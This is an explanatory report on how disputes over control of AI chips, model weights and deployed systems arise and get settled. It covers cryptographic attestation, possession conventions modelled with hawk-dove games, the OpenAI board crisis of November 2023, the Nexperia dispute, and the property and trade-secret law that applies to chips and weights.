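# Settling disputes over who controls AI compute, model weights and deployed systems

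## What does it mean to control compute, model weights or a deployed system?

Companies and governments that build, host or buy artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about who may decide what happens to it. For example, a developer may train a model on rented chips, give a copy to a cloud company and sell a ministry access to it, which gives each of them some control over the model. When they disagree, they often have no court with authority over all of them and no rule that they all accept.

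Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which are stored as files. Anyone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. A deployed system is a model in use, together with the software, permissions and machines around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software, so a thief who copied the weights of the model GPT-5 would still not have ChatGPT.

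### Five kinds of control

De facto control is the practical ability to use, change, copy, withhold or stop something, whether or not one is entitled to. It can come from holding the hardware, files or keys, being able to retrain or update the model, or being able to cut off supply or power. A legal right is another kind of control, and whoever holds it may have no de facto control.

The plainest form of control is holding the hardware or the files. This control can shift easily because companies routinely move files in the course of business. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs Bedrock, a service that rents out access to other companies' models. *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, explains that when a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's staff run and the developer cannot enter. Each developer has one such account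 in every region where Bedrock operates. The developer keeps its own copy but has no access to the service's logs or to what customers type.

Someone can hold an encrypted file without being able to use it. For the purposes of a dispute, then, possessing a digital file means having a usable copy or the keys to one. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock service that has customized a model can encrypt it with its own key, which Amazon then uses under a permission, called a grant, from the customer's account. The file sits on Amazon's machines, but the customer decides whether Amazon can read it, though the customer still has to trust Amazon's key service.

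Google lets customers with strict security rules run its Gemini models in their own data centres, on NVIDIA chips that support confidential computing. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe this as cryptographic protection for data in use, inside an isolated part of the hardware. In one version, which VentureBeat reported in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, the server belongs to the cloud company Cirrascale or to the customer, and the model is held only in memory and disappears when the power is cut. If the protection works, the customer has the server and can switch it off but cannot extract the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much more extensive system, in which chips would encrypt weights during training and nobody could run the model outside authorised environments until an oversight body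 issued a key. The paper acknowledges that this would not prevent misuse by people inside those environments.

The ability to retrain or update a model matters more over months than over days. A party running a finished model has to go back to the developer for a better one, unless it has the weights, skill and compute to adapt the model itself.

Cutting off supply or power is a purely negative kind of control, since it lets a party stop a system but not use it. Cloud companies reserve the right to do this in their contracts. Under its standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or materially breaches the agreement. It may also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or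 government requests. Large customers, including governments, may negotiate different terms. Electricity companies and chip makers have similar control over the data centre itself.

The last form of control is a legal right. Title is a legally recognized right to a thing, and a contract can add narrower rights, such as a right to forbid certain uses. These rights give control only to the extent that courts can enforce them against whoever has the machines, files or keys.

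### One model, four parties

Suppose a developer's model runs in a rented data centre, on another firm's chips, for a government customer. The table shows what each party could do immediately, lawfully or not, without anyone else's consent.

| Party | What it has | What it can do today | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own copy of the weights; the means to train a successor; rights under law and contract | Train a new version and withhold it; stop giving support; sue | Read the customer's prompts; alter or stop the copy in use |
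| Data-centre operator | The machines, the power switch and a working copy of the model | Suspend the account; shut the machines down; copy the files, unless someone else's keys protect them | Produce the developer's next version |
| Chip maker | The chip designs; the keys that certify its chips as genuine; the supply of new ones | Refuse further chips, repairs and software updates | Run the model or read its output |
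| Government customer | Access to the model; its own prompts and results; powers under statute | Put the model to any use it will perform, including uses the contract forbids; stop using it; invoke its legal powers | Produce the next version; keep the service going if the operator shuts it down |

The developer's row shows weak control because it follows the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copy in use or see the department's prompts. Cloud companies and the department tested each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. The company's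 ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans was purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic also could not send out an update as a software company would, because changing a Claude model means training a new one to replace it.

A government also has a legal option that no private customer has. During the same dispute, the Secretary of War warned that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a US statute, to compel Anthropic to supply its services without the restrictions. Nobody in the table has all five kinds of control, and the party with the best claim to own the model has the least control over the running copy.

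### Why chips and weights behave differently in a dispute

Compute is a rival good, meaning that while one party uses a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives this as a main reason for governing AI through its hardware, since people can identify, count and track chips, whereas trained models are easy to share and one person's use of a model doesn't limit anyone else's. Chips are therefore fairly ordinary objects for a court or an arbitrator, and an order to return them makes sense because the party that returns them no longer has them.

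No order can give back the time lost during a dispute. NVIDIA's H100, for example, is a chip that data centres have used widely since 2023. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market study by SemiAnalysis, put the price of a one-year rental contract at $2.35 per chip per hour in March 2026. At that rate, leaving 10,000 chips idle means losing $564,000 in rent a day, or about $51 million over a ninety-day dispute.

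An idle chip always loses rental time during a dispute, and if the dispute lasts long enough, its rental price falls too. In a shorter dispute, whether the price falls depends on the market. The same H100 contract had cost only $1.70 an hour in October 2025, so an owner who got the chips back after that winter could have rented them out for more than before. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices across 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are a rough guide because the listings behind them change from month to month.

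Unlike chips, model weights can be stolen without the owner losing them. The thief takes a copy, so the owner may learn of the theft only when a suspiciously similar model appears elsewhere. If a court then orders the other side to return the file, the owner receives something it already had. The order restores the owner's exclusive control only if all other copies are deleted, and it is hard to prove that none remain. Weights that a developer has published cannot be returned at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because anyone who has downloaded the files can modify, host or share them without the developer seeing it.

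Safeguards for weights therefore have to be in place before a dispute begins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how one state could monitor every use another state makes of a model. It suggests confining the weights to a small number of known sites from training onwards, with security that an outsider can verify is strong enough to hold even against insiders. A single unknown copy on an unknown cluster would defeat this arrangement, and the paper warns that reaching that level of security against the most capable states could take many years.

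Weights do lose value over time, because freely downloadable models catch up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates that the best of these trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that gap holds, exclusive possession of a leading model is worth most in its first year or so, and by the time a three-year lawsuit over it ends, the public will be able to download a roughly equivalent model for free.

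A deployed system is harder to hand over than compute or model weights because running it requires several firms to keep cooperating. The people who depend on it also need it to keep working during a dispute. The Department of War gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even after declaring the company a risk to national security.

### Disagreements over facts, entitlement and the standard

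Parties to these disputes can disagree about what happened, who has the better right under a rule, or which rule should apply. A single dispute usually involves all three. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, and senior US officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models by training their own on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported both events in its issue *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

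The two sides disagreed partly about facts. Nobody outside the company knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced NVIDIA chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. Evidence could in principle settle both points, but it would not settle whether Moonshot was entitled to do what it did. If the chips were in Thailand, someone would still have to decide whether the export rules of the time allowed a Chinese company to use them remotely. If Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, someone would also have to decide whether it had accepted terms that forbade this.

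Parties can also dispute which standard applies. Kratsios and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, framed distillation as "stealing", while others might call it a breach of contract or ordinary competition. A perfect measurement of how much Kimi drew on Claude would not decide among these, because the parties would disagree about what the number means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about treaties: even solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations leaves open whether that limit serves the treaty's purpose.

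A shared standard and a neutral authority would help parties settle such a dispute, but having one does not give them the other. A shared standard is a rule or measure that all parties accept before they know whom it favours. A neutral authority is a body that all parties accept as judge and that none of them controls.

Two companies may trust the same arbitrator to decide whether one company's model derives from the other's, but never have agreed what "derives" means. If the arbitrator orders a statistical comparison, the result is a score for how similar the models are. Because the companies did not agree in advance on a measure of derivation, the arbitrator has to decide what score is high enough after seeing the result, and the loser can fairly object that nobody knew the rule beforehand.

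Two governments could agree on a cap for the largest training runs, specifying the exact number of operations and how to count them, but appoint no inspector or tribunal. Each government would then count its own operations, and if one accused the other, the accused would judge its own case. They would have a clear rule but nobody whose finding both must accept. Even parties that agree on a rule and a judge still need someone able to enforce the decision against whoever has the chips or the files.

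### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal for settling questions of fact without taking one party's word.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used standard for computing hashes, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string. If one number among a trillion weights changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. The string also reveals nothing useful about the weights.

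A hash lets a developer commit to a file without showing it. When training ends, the developer can compute the hash of its weights and lodge it with a timestamping service. Using several services prevents any one of them from falsifying the date. The developer can later show the file to an arbitrator, who computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the file existed by that date and has not changed since. For something guessable, such as a yes or a no, the developer adds a long random number before hashing, because otherwise an opponent could hash both answers and see which one matches. The commitment does not show who made the file, since a thief can also commit to stolen weights. It also does not help to recognise a modified copy, since even slight retraining changes the whole hash.

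A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has a pair of linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key and a hash of the message to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. The check assumes that the private key has stayed secret and that the public key belongs to the person named, and it does not show that the message is true.

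Attestation puts both tools inside a chip. The manufacturer seals a private key into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. As the chip starts up, it hashes each layer of software it loads. A checker, perhaps in another country, sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs a statement containing that number, its own identity and the hashes. The random number prevents the chip's owner from replaying an old statement. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software the checker has already examined.

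If all this works, the checker knows that a genuine chip of a certain type is running certain software. To learn which model the chip is running, the checker needs software that also hashes the weights and includes the result in the statement. Even then, the checker can't tell from one chip's statement whether there are thousands of undeclared chips elsewhere. The manufacturer also has to be honest and competent. A government that suspects a foreign chip maker of keeping spare keys has no reason to believe a statement, even if its signature is valid. Some of these features are already common in AI chips because they help protect against hackers, but Baker and colleagues found unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges in using them between states, including untrusted suppliers. They expect that cheats could get round such checks until research has advanced substantially.

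## Why does the party in possession so often prevail?

When two parties claim the same chips or model, the one that already has them often keeps them. This is partly because the holder can go on using them while the other side has to pay for a lawsuit or a fight. But people also give way to holders when they are able to fight. One explanation is that respect for possession is a convention, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it.

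### Possession as the obvious answer

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), imagined strangers who form a society and agree to leave one another's possessions alone, but still have to decide who gets what. Hume thought they could not give each thing to the person it suits best, because it may suit several people and everyone judges such questions in their own favour. He thought the easiest solution was for everyone to keep what they already have, because this requires no agreement about merit and people are attached to what they are used to.

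The American economist Thomas Schelling gave a more general account of obvious answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of these answers, which had no other special merit. Schelling called such an answer a focal point and argued that focal points also help to settle conflicts. A party may accept the obvious answer even if it dislikes it, because it knows of no other answer that each side would expect the other to accept.

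Parties who share no standard for dividing assets can use possession instead, although everyone can see in advance whom it favours. Suppose a cloud company and an AI developer end a joint project that has chips in both companies' buildings. They can immediately apply the rule that each keeps the machines in its own building. Dividing the machines by contribution might be fairer, but the companies would first have to agree how much a year of engineering is worth compared with a cheap power contract.

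### Hawks, doves and bourgeois

Biologists have used a simple game to show how a rule favoring the party in possession can last without a judge or police. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, considered two animals competing for a prize worth V. An animal playing "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. An animal playing "dove" makes a show of force but retreats if attacked. Losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by C.

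When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves settle without injury, and each gets V/2 on average.

Now suppose one animal was there first, but this makes it no stronger and the prize no more valuable to it. The animals can then use a third strategy, which biologists came to call "bourgeois", of fighting when they hold the prize and yielding when they do not. Each animal is the holder in half of its contests. The strategy is stable if no animal can do better by switching when all the others use it.

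Take V = 4 and C = 10. When two bourgeois animals meet, the holder gets 4 and the latecomer gets 0, so a bourgeois animal averages 2. A hawk among bourgeois animals meets a holder half the time and fights, for an expected loss of 3. The other half of the time its opponent yields and it gains 4, so it averages 0.5. A dove gets nothing from holders and an average of 2 from latecomers, so it averages 1. Hawks and doves both do worse than the bourgeois animals, so the convention is stable.

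Maynard Smith and Parker found some evidence among hamadryas baboons that the party in possession often prevails. The primatologist Hans Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, the newcomer avoided a conflict and left the pair alone. Kummer later repeated the test with another female and the males' roles swapped, and again the first male to arrive kept the female. Superior strength could not explain both results, though a test on two males is slight evidence for a general rule.

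### When control is worth more than a fight costs

If the prize rises to V = 12 while C stays at 10, a fight between two hawks has an expected gain of 1 for each. A hawk among bourgeois animals now averages 6.5, halfway between 1 and 12, while bourgeois animals average only 6 against each other. Always fighting therefore does better than respecting possession, and the convention breaks down, as it does under these rules whenever V exceeds C. Once every animal fights, each averages 1 instead of 6, but an animal that went back to yielding on its own would get even less.

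A company might therefore respect a rival's hold on a data centre while only ordinary profits are at stake, but stop if it believed that the model inside would decide who dominates the market. A government might also stop if it thought the model would decide a war. V depends on what the parties believe, so even false news of a breakthrough could undermine the convention overnight.

A low cost of fighting has the same effect. Leaving 10,000 H100 chips idle for ninety days costs about $51 million in rent, at the price quoted earlier. That would deter a small cloud company, but hardly a government that thought the model was worth billions. Secretly copying the weights might cost an attacker even less.

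Maynard Smith and Parker also expected more fighting where the loser has no alternative. A developer that can rent chips from another supplier has less reason to fight over a particular data centre than one that export rules have shut out of the market. Spare supply therefore makes possession more secure, because a rival would gain less by challenging the possessor.

### When both sides think they are the holder

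The convention also requires both sides to know who the holder is. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males occupy hilltops and wait there for females. A newcomer normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. The biologist Lawrence Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the days between, so each was the occupant whenever it was there. After two weeks he released both on the hilltop on the same day, and they fought for a long time and damaged each other before one gave up.

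A small extension of the game, which is not in Maynard Smith and Parker's paper, shows how much confusion about roles the convention can tolerate. Suppose again that V = 4 and C = 10, but that in a fraction e of contests both sides believe they are the holder. In the rest, both know their roles. Two bourgeois players then fight with probability e, each losing 3 on average, and otherwise average 2 as before. Their overall average is 2(1 − e) − 3e, or 2 − 5e. A dove gets nothing when its opponent wrongly believes it is the holder and otherwise averages 1, so it earns 1 − e. The dove therefore does better when e is greater than 1/4.

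| Strategy played against bourgeois | V = 4, C = 10 | V = 12, C = 10 | V = 4, C = 10, with confusion e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 6 | 2 − 5e |
| Hawk | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 − 3.5e |
| Dove | 1 | 3 | 1 − e |

Confusion over who the holder is narrows the gap between hawk and bourgeois, but a hawk still does worse as long as some contests have a clear holder. The convention fails because standing firm becomes too dangerous for those who think they are holders. When e is above 1/4, the stable outcome is for them to fight only some of the time (in 60 per cent of contests if e is 1/2), so neither side can predict from possession what the other will do.

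Copied weights are an extreme case because, after a theft, the owner and the thief both have a usable copy. Both are in possession, so e is close to 1. They could instead follow a rule that the first holder wins, but they would need proof of who had the file first. A timestamped hash can show that a party had it by a certain date, but not that nobody else had it earlier.

The same problem arises when a data centre's operator has the machines but nobody can use them without another party's keys. A lease of a whole data centre, such as the one covering Colossus in Memphis, also divides control between owner and tenant. Hume held that we possess a thing when we have the power to use it, but his definition does not resolve this problem because neither party has that power alone.

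Hume knew that his definition of possession left hard cases. He retold an old story of two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gate before the other arrived. Hume thought the dispute could not be decided, because people have no precise standard for what counts as taking possession. Courts have developed more detailed tests, but a foreign party may not accept them. Parties that share a system can reduce the confusion by agreeing in advance which of them counts as the holder in a dispute, for instance whoever has the keys.

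### A stable rule can still be unfair

The opposite convention, in which the holder yields and the latecomer fights, is equally stable in the basic game. Swapping the roles does not change the payoffs. At V = 4 and C = 10, players who follow this convention earn 2 from each other, while a hawk earns 0.5 against them and a dove earns 1. Parker and Rubenstein likewise note in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either convention can be stable if fighting does enough damage.

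The usual rule, that the holder wins, has practical advantages. If holders always yielded, a data centre would change hands whenever a new claimant turned up, and nobody would want to build one. But the game gives no reason to think the holder deserves to win, because it explains only how a rule can keep order, and an unjust rule can do that too.

Hume himself objected that respect for possession rewards seizure. He thought that always favouring the present possessor would be pernicious, since nobody would ever have to give anything back and every injustice would be rewarded. He accepted that rule only for the founding of a society. After that, he preferred other grounds, such as who had the thing first or who had held it for a long time.

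The objection is especially strong for AI. A company that expects possession to decide a future dispute has a reason to copy the weights now, or to insist that the chips sit in its own building. The game leaves out this incentive to seize things before a contest begins, because Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that an animal's strategy has no influence on whether it becomes the holder.

The usual defense of deferring to the possessor is that disputing every holding would be worse. In the game with V = 4 and C = 10, players who fought over everything would lose 3 per contest on average instead of gaining 2. Hume thought that people dislike leaving property undecided even briefly, because it invites violence. But he conceded in *Of the transference of property by consent* that the rules of possession depend heavily on chance and often match people badly with what they own.

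This is a good argument against reopening old and settled holdings, but a much weaker defence of someone who stole a model last week. A rule that recent thieves must return what they took would lead to few disputes if people could reliably identify the thefts, and it would discourage further theft. Hume too held that present possession does not outweigh first possession unless it has been long and uninterrupted. But applying such a rule requires someone to establish who had the thing first and then make the present holder give it up, and parties that share no court may have nobody to do either.

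### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal authority to do so. A nonprofit controlled the commercial company, and the nonprofit's directors did not answer to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

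The board had authority but little practical control. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff were free to leave. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a new research group at Microsoft would be led by Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that included only one of the four directors who had removed him.

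At OpenAI, de facto control prevailed over legal authority within five days, but the bourgeois game explains this only in part. In the game, one side visibly holds the prize and the other gives way. But at OpenAI the board had authority over the company and its weights, Microsoft had the machines, and the staff knew how to train the next model. Altman's side won because it could rebuild elsewhere, while the directors could have kept the existing models but would have lost almost everyone able to improve them. This was a difference in bargaining strength, which Maynard Smith and Parker treat separately from who was there first.

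The letter also does not prove that the staff thought Altman had the better claim, because they had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

The board kept its formal powers. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent. The 2023 directors lost because they could not use their authority against people whose cooperation the company needed.

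### Nexperia since 2025

The fight over Nexperia has lasted much longer. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips, but the dispute shows what can happen when one side has a plant and the other has the supplies and systems the plant needs. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

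Neither half of Nexperia could work without the other. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament. Nexperia's plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, packaged them and tested them.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs issued an order that let him block transfers of Nexperia's equipment and knowledge. He believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving them to a foreign company of his own. The minister denied that the order was a takeover. Some of Nexperia's directors also went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam. In October the court suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator.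 Meanwhile, on 4 October, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

On 18 October 2025, the Chinese unit told its staff to obey only its own management, according to Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). The following May, Nexperia (2026) accused the Chinese managers of refusing to pay other parts of the company, misappropriating corporate seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese unit complained that head office had stopped sending it wafers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In March 2026, head office disabled the computer accounts of all employees in China, Tom's Hardware reported.

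Each side now owns something that the other controls. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Dutch judiciary's summary of a February 2026 ruling, states that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. Nexperia (2026) acknowledged in August that it has no control over the five Chinese subsidiaries it owns.

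The two governments backed down fairly quickly. China began allowing exports again, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025. Yet a year later the company was still divided along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Managers on each side had kept the plants they were already running.

The courts have not changed this, because each can enforce its orders only where it has power over people or assets. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan, China, froze Nexperia's shares in the Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered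 Wingtech to withdraw its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, only about 7 per cent of what it paid for Nexperia. Wingtech said that the ruling has no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Respect for possession kept each side out of the other's factories, but the fight was still expensive. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia's one-off losses for 2025 were $1.18 billion, more than half of that year's revenue. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93 per cent lower than a year earlier. Honda, which wasn't part of the dispute, had to stop making some of its cars for lack of chips.

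Both sides have been replacing what they lost. An executive of the Chinese unit said it began mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its Dutch wafers, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Nexperia has found other suppliers, and Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reported that its revenue rose 9.3 per cent to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026. A supplier of advanced AI chips may be much harder to replace, because far fewer companies can make them. A party holding a data centre full of these chips would then depend for longer on whoever supplies new ones or holds the keys.

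The court-appointed managers proposed a settlement that largely followed possession. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations, and outside investors would take majority control of the rest, leaving Wingtech a minority stake. Wingtech refused and called the managers' conduct an expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* points out that even if Wingtech changed its mind, the parties could not divide up the Chinese subsidiaries before August 2029 unless the Dongguan court first lifted its freeze.

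## What does the law recognise as possession or ownership of chips and weights?

Courts count possession in a party's favour, but they let someone with a better right take the item back. Chips are ordinary goods, so courts can apply centuries-old rules to them. Those rules fit model weights badly, so a developer has to rely on a combination of trade secret, copyright, contract and anti-hacking law.

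### Chips: title, leases and loans

English and American courts treat title as relative, so they ask which of the parties before them has the better right to a thing, not who owns it against the whole world. In the classic English case, Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice gave back the setting without the stones. The boy won because his earlier possession gave him a better right to the jewel than anyone except the true owner.

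This rule protects even dishonest holders. In Costello v Chief Constable of Derbyshire (2001), the police had seized a car and kept it after their legal power to hold it ran out. The trial judge found that the car was stolen and that Costello knew it. The Court of Appeal still ordered the police to return it to him, because nobody had identified the owner and the police had no right to keep it. A company with stolen chips could likewise recover them from a landlord who took them without a legal right, although it would lose to the owner.

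In most countries a thief cannot pass on ownership, so even an honest buyer has to give stolen chips back. Italy, however, protects buyers who acted in good faith. In Winkworth v Christie's (1980), thieves took art from an English house and sold it in Italy, and the buyer later sent it to London for auction. The English judge held that Italian law decided whether the buyer had become the owner, because the art was in Italy when it was sold. Stolen chips could therefore gain a new lawful owner if they were sold to a good-faith buyer in a country with a rule like Italy's.

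When chips are leased, the owner keeps title and the lessee takes possession. A lessee who pays the rent may keep the chips until the lease ends, even if the owner wants them back sooner. Most cloud customers have no such right, because they buy a service and the provider chooses which machines to run it on. If the provider wrongly suspends the account, the customer can sue for breach of contract but usually cannot claim any particular chip.

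Lenders can also acquire rights in chips. In March 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion. According to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026), the borrower is a company set up for the purpose, which owns the chips. It is due to repay the loan by 2032 from what Meta pays for the computing capacity. The lenders of a $3.1 billion loan to a CoreWeave subsidiary in May have security over substantially all of the subsidiary's assets and a guarantee from the parent company, according to the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

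If such a borrower defaults, the lender can take the chips without going to court if it can do so without breaching the peace. This rule comes from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every US state has adopted. The lender may also disable the equipment and leave it where it is. But a lender's agents cannot lawfully force their way into a guarded data centre, so they need the operator's cooperation or a court order. If the borrower files for bankruptcy, the lender must stop repossession until the court allows it. Lenders may prefer to keep the chips running and collect the customer's payments.

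Chips can serve as security for a loan even where export rules should have kept them out. Indulgexpress' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China* reports that a Shanghai company borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a local bank against a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips. Shipping these chips to China requires US approval, but breaking an export rule does not in itself transfer ownership. US authorities can seize illegally exported goods only where they can reach them, and a Chinese court asked to enforce the loan might care little about how the rack arrived.

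### Weights as trade secrets

Trade-secret law is probably the best protection for unpublished weights. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages, and in extraordinary cases can have the files seized before the defendant hears of the lawsuit.

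The European Union's 2016 trade-secrets directive comes close to a rule of possession for information, because it defines the holder of a trade secret as anyone who lawfully controls it. The directive also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that the directive covers a model retrained from them, but it would have to persuade a court that a model counts as "goods".

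Trade secret law does not protect a developer against a rival that independently trains an equally good model. It also does not stop people from using weights that have become public, although the person who leaked them remains liable. US law permits reverse engineering, but courts have not settled whether distilling a model through mass queries, in breach of the developer's terms, counts as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

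Even a developer with good evidence of theft may have no claim against the rival that hired the thief. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI poached its staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She thought the allegations might point to theft by former employees but not to misconduct by OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

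xAI tried again, focusing on a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking about his work. Lin called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process" and dismissed the case for good on 15 June, as MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

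The ruling did not decide whether weights can be trade secrets. It also did not address how xAI could have shown that a stolen file had influenced any part of OpenAI's models, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* presents as perhaps the harder problem. Statistical tests may help show this when the stolen file is itself a model, but they are much less useful for a stolen training method.

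### Is there a human author?

Copyright would give a developer more than trade-secret law does, because it binds people who have signed no agreement and survives publication. But a federal appeals court held in Thaler v Perlmutter (2025) that US copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner had named his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Mills's *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (2026). This left the ruling in place but did not make it binding nationwide.

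No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. People write the training code, choose the data and decide the size of a model, but a mathematical procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, and no person picks any of them. A developer could argue that copyright should protect weights as it protects compiled programs, which a compiler also produces automatically from source code. The comparison is weak because a compiled program expresses what the programmer wrote, while the same training code produces very different weights if the data changes.

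British law might be more favourable to developers. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer would still have to convince a court that a file of numbers is an original literary work. The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it covers the cost of collecting existing material, not of creating new data. A database must also consist of items that users can look up individually, whereas a single weight means nothing by itself.

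### What a contract adds

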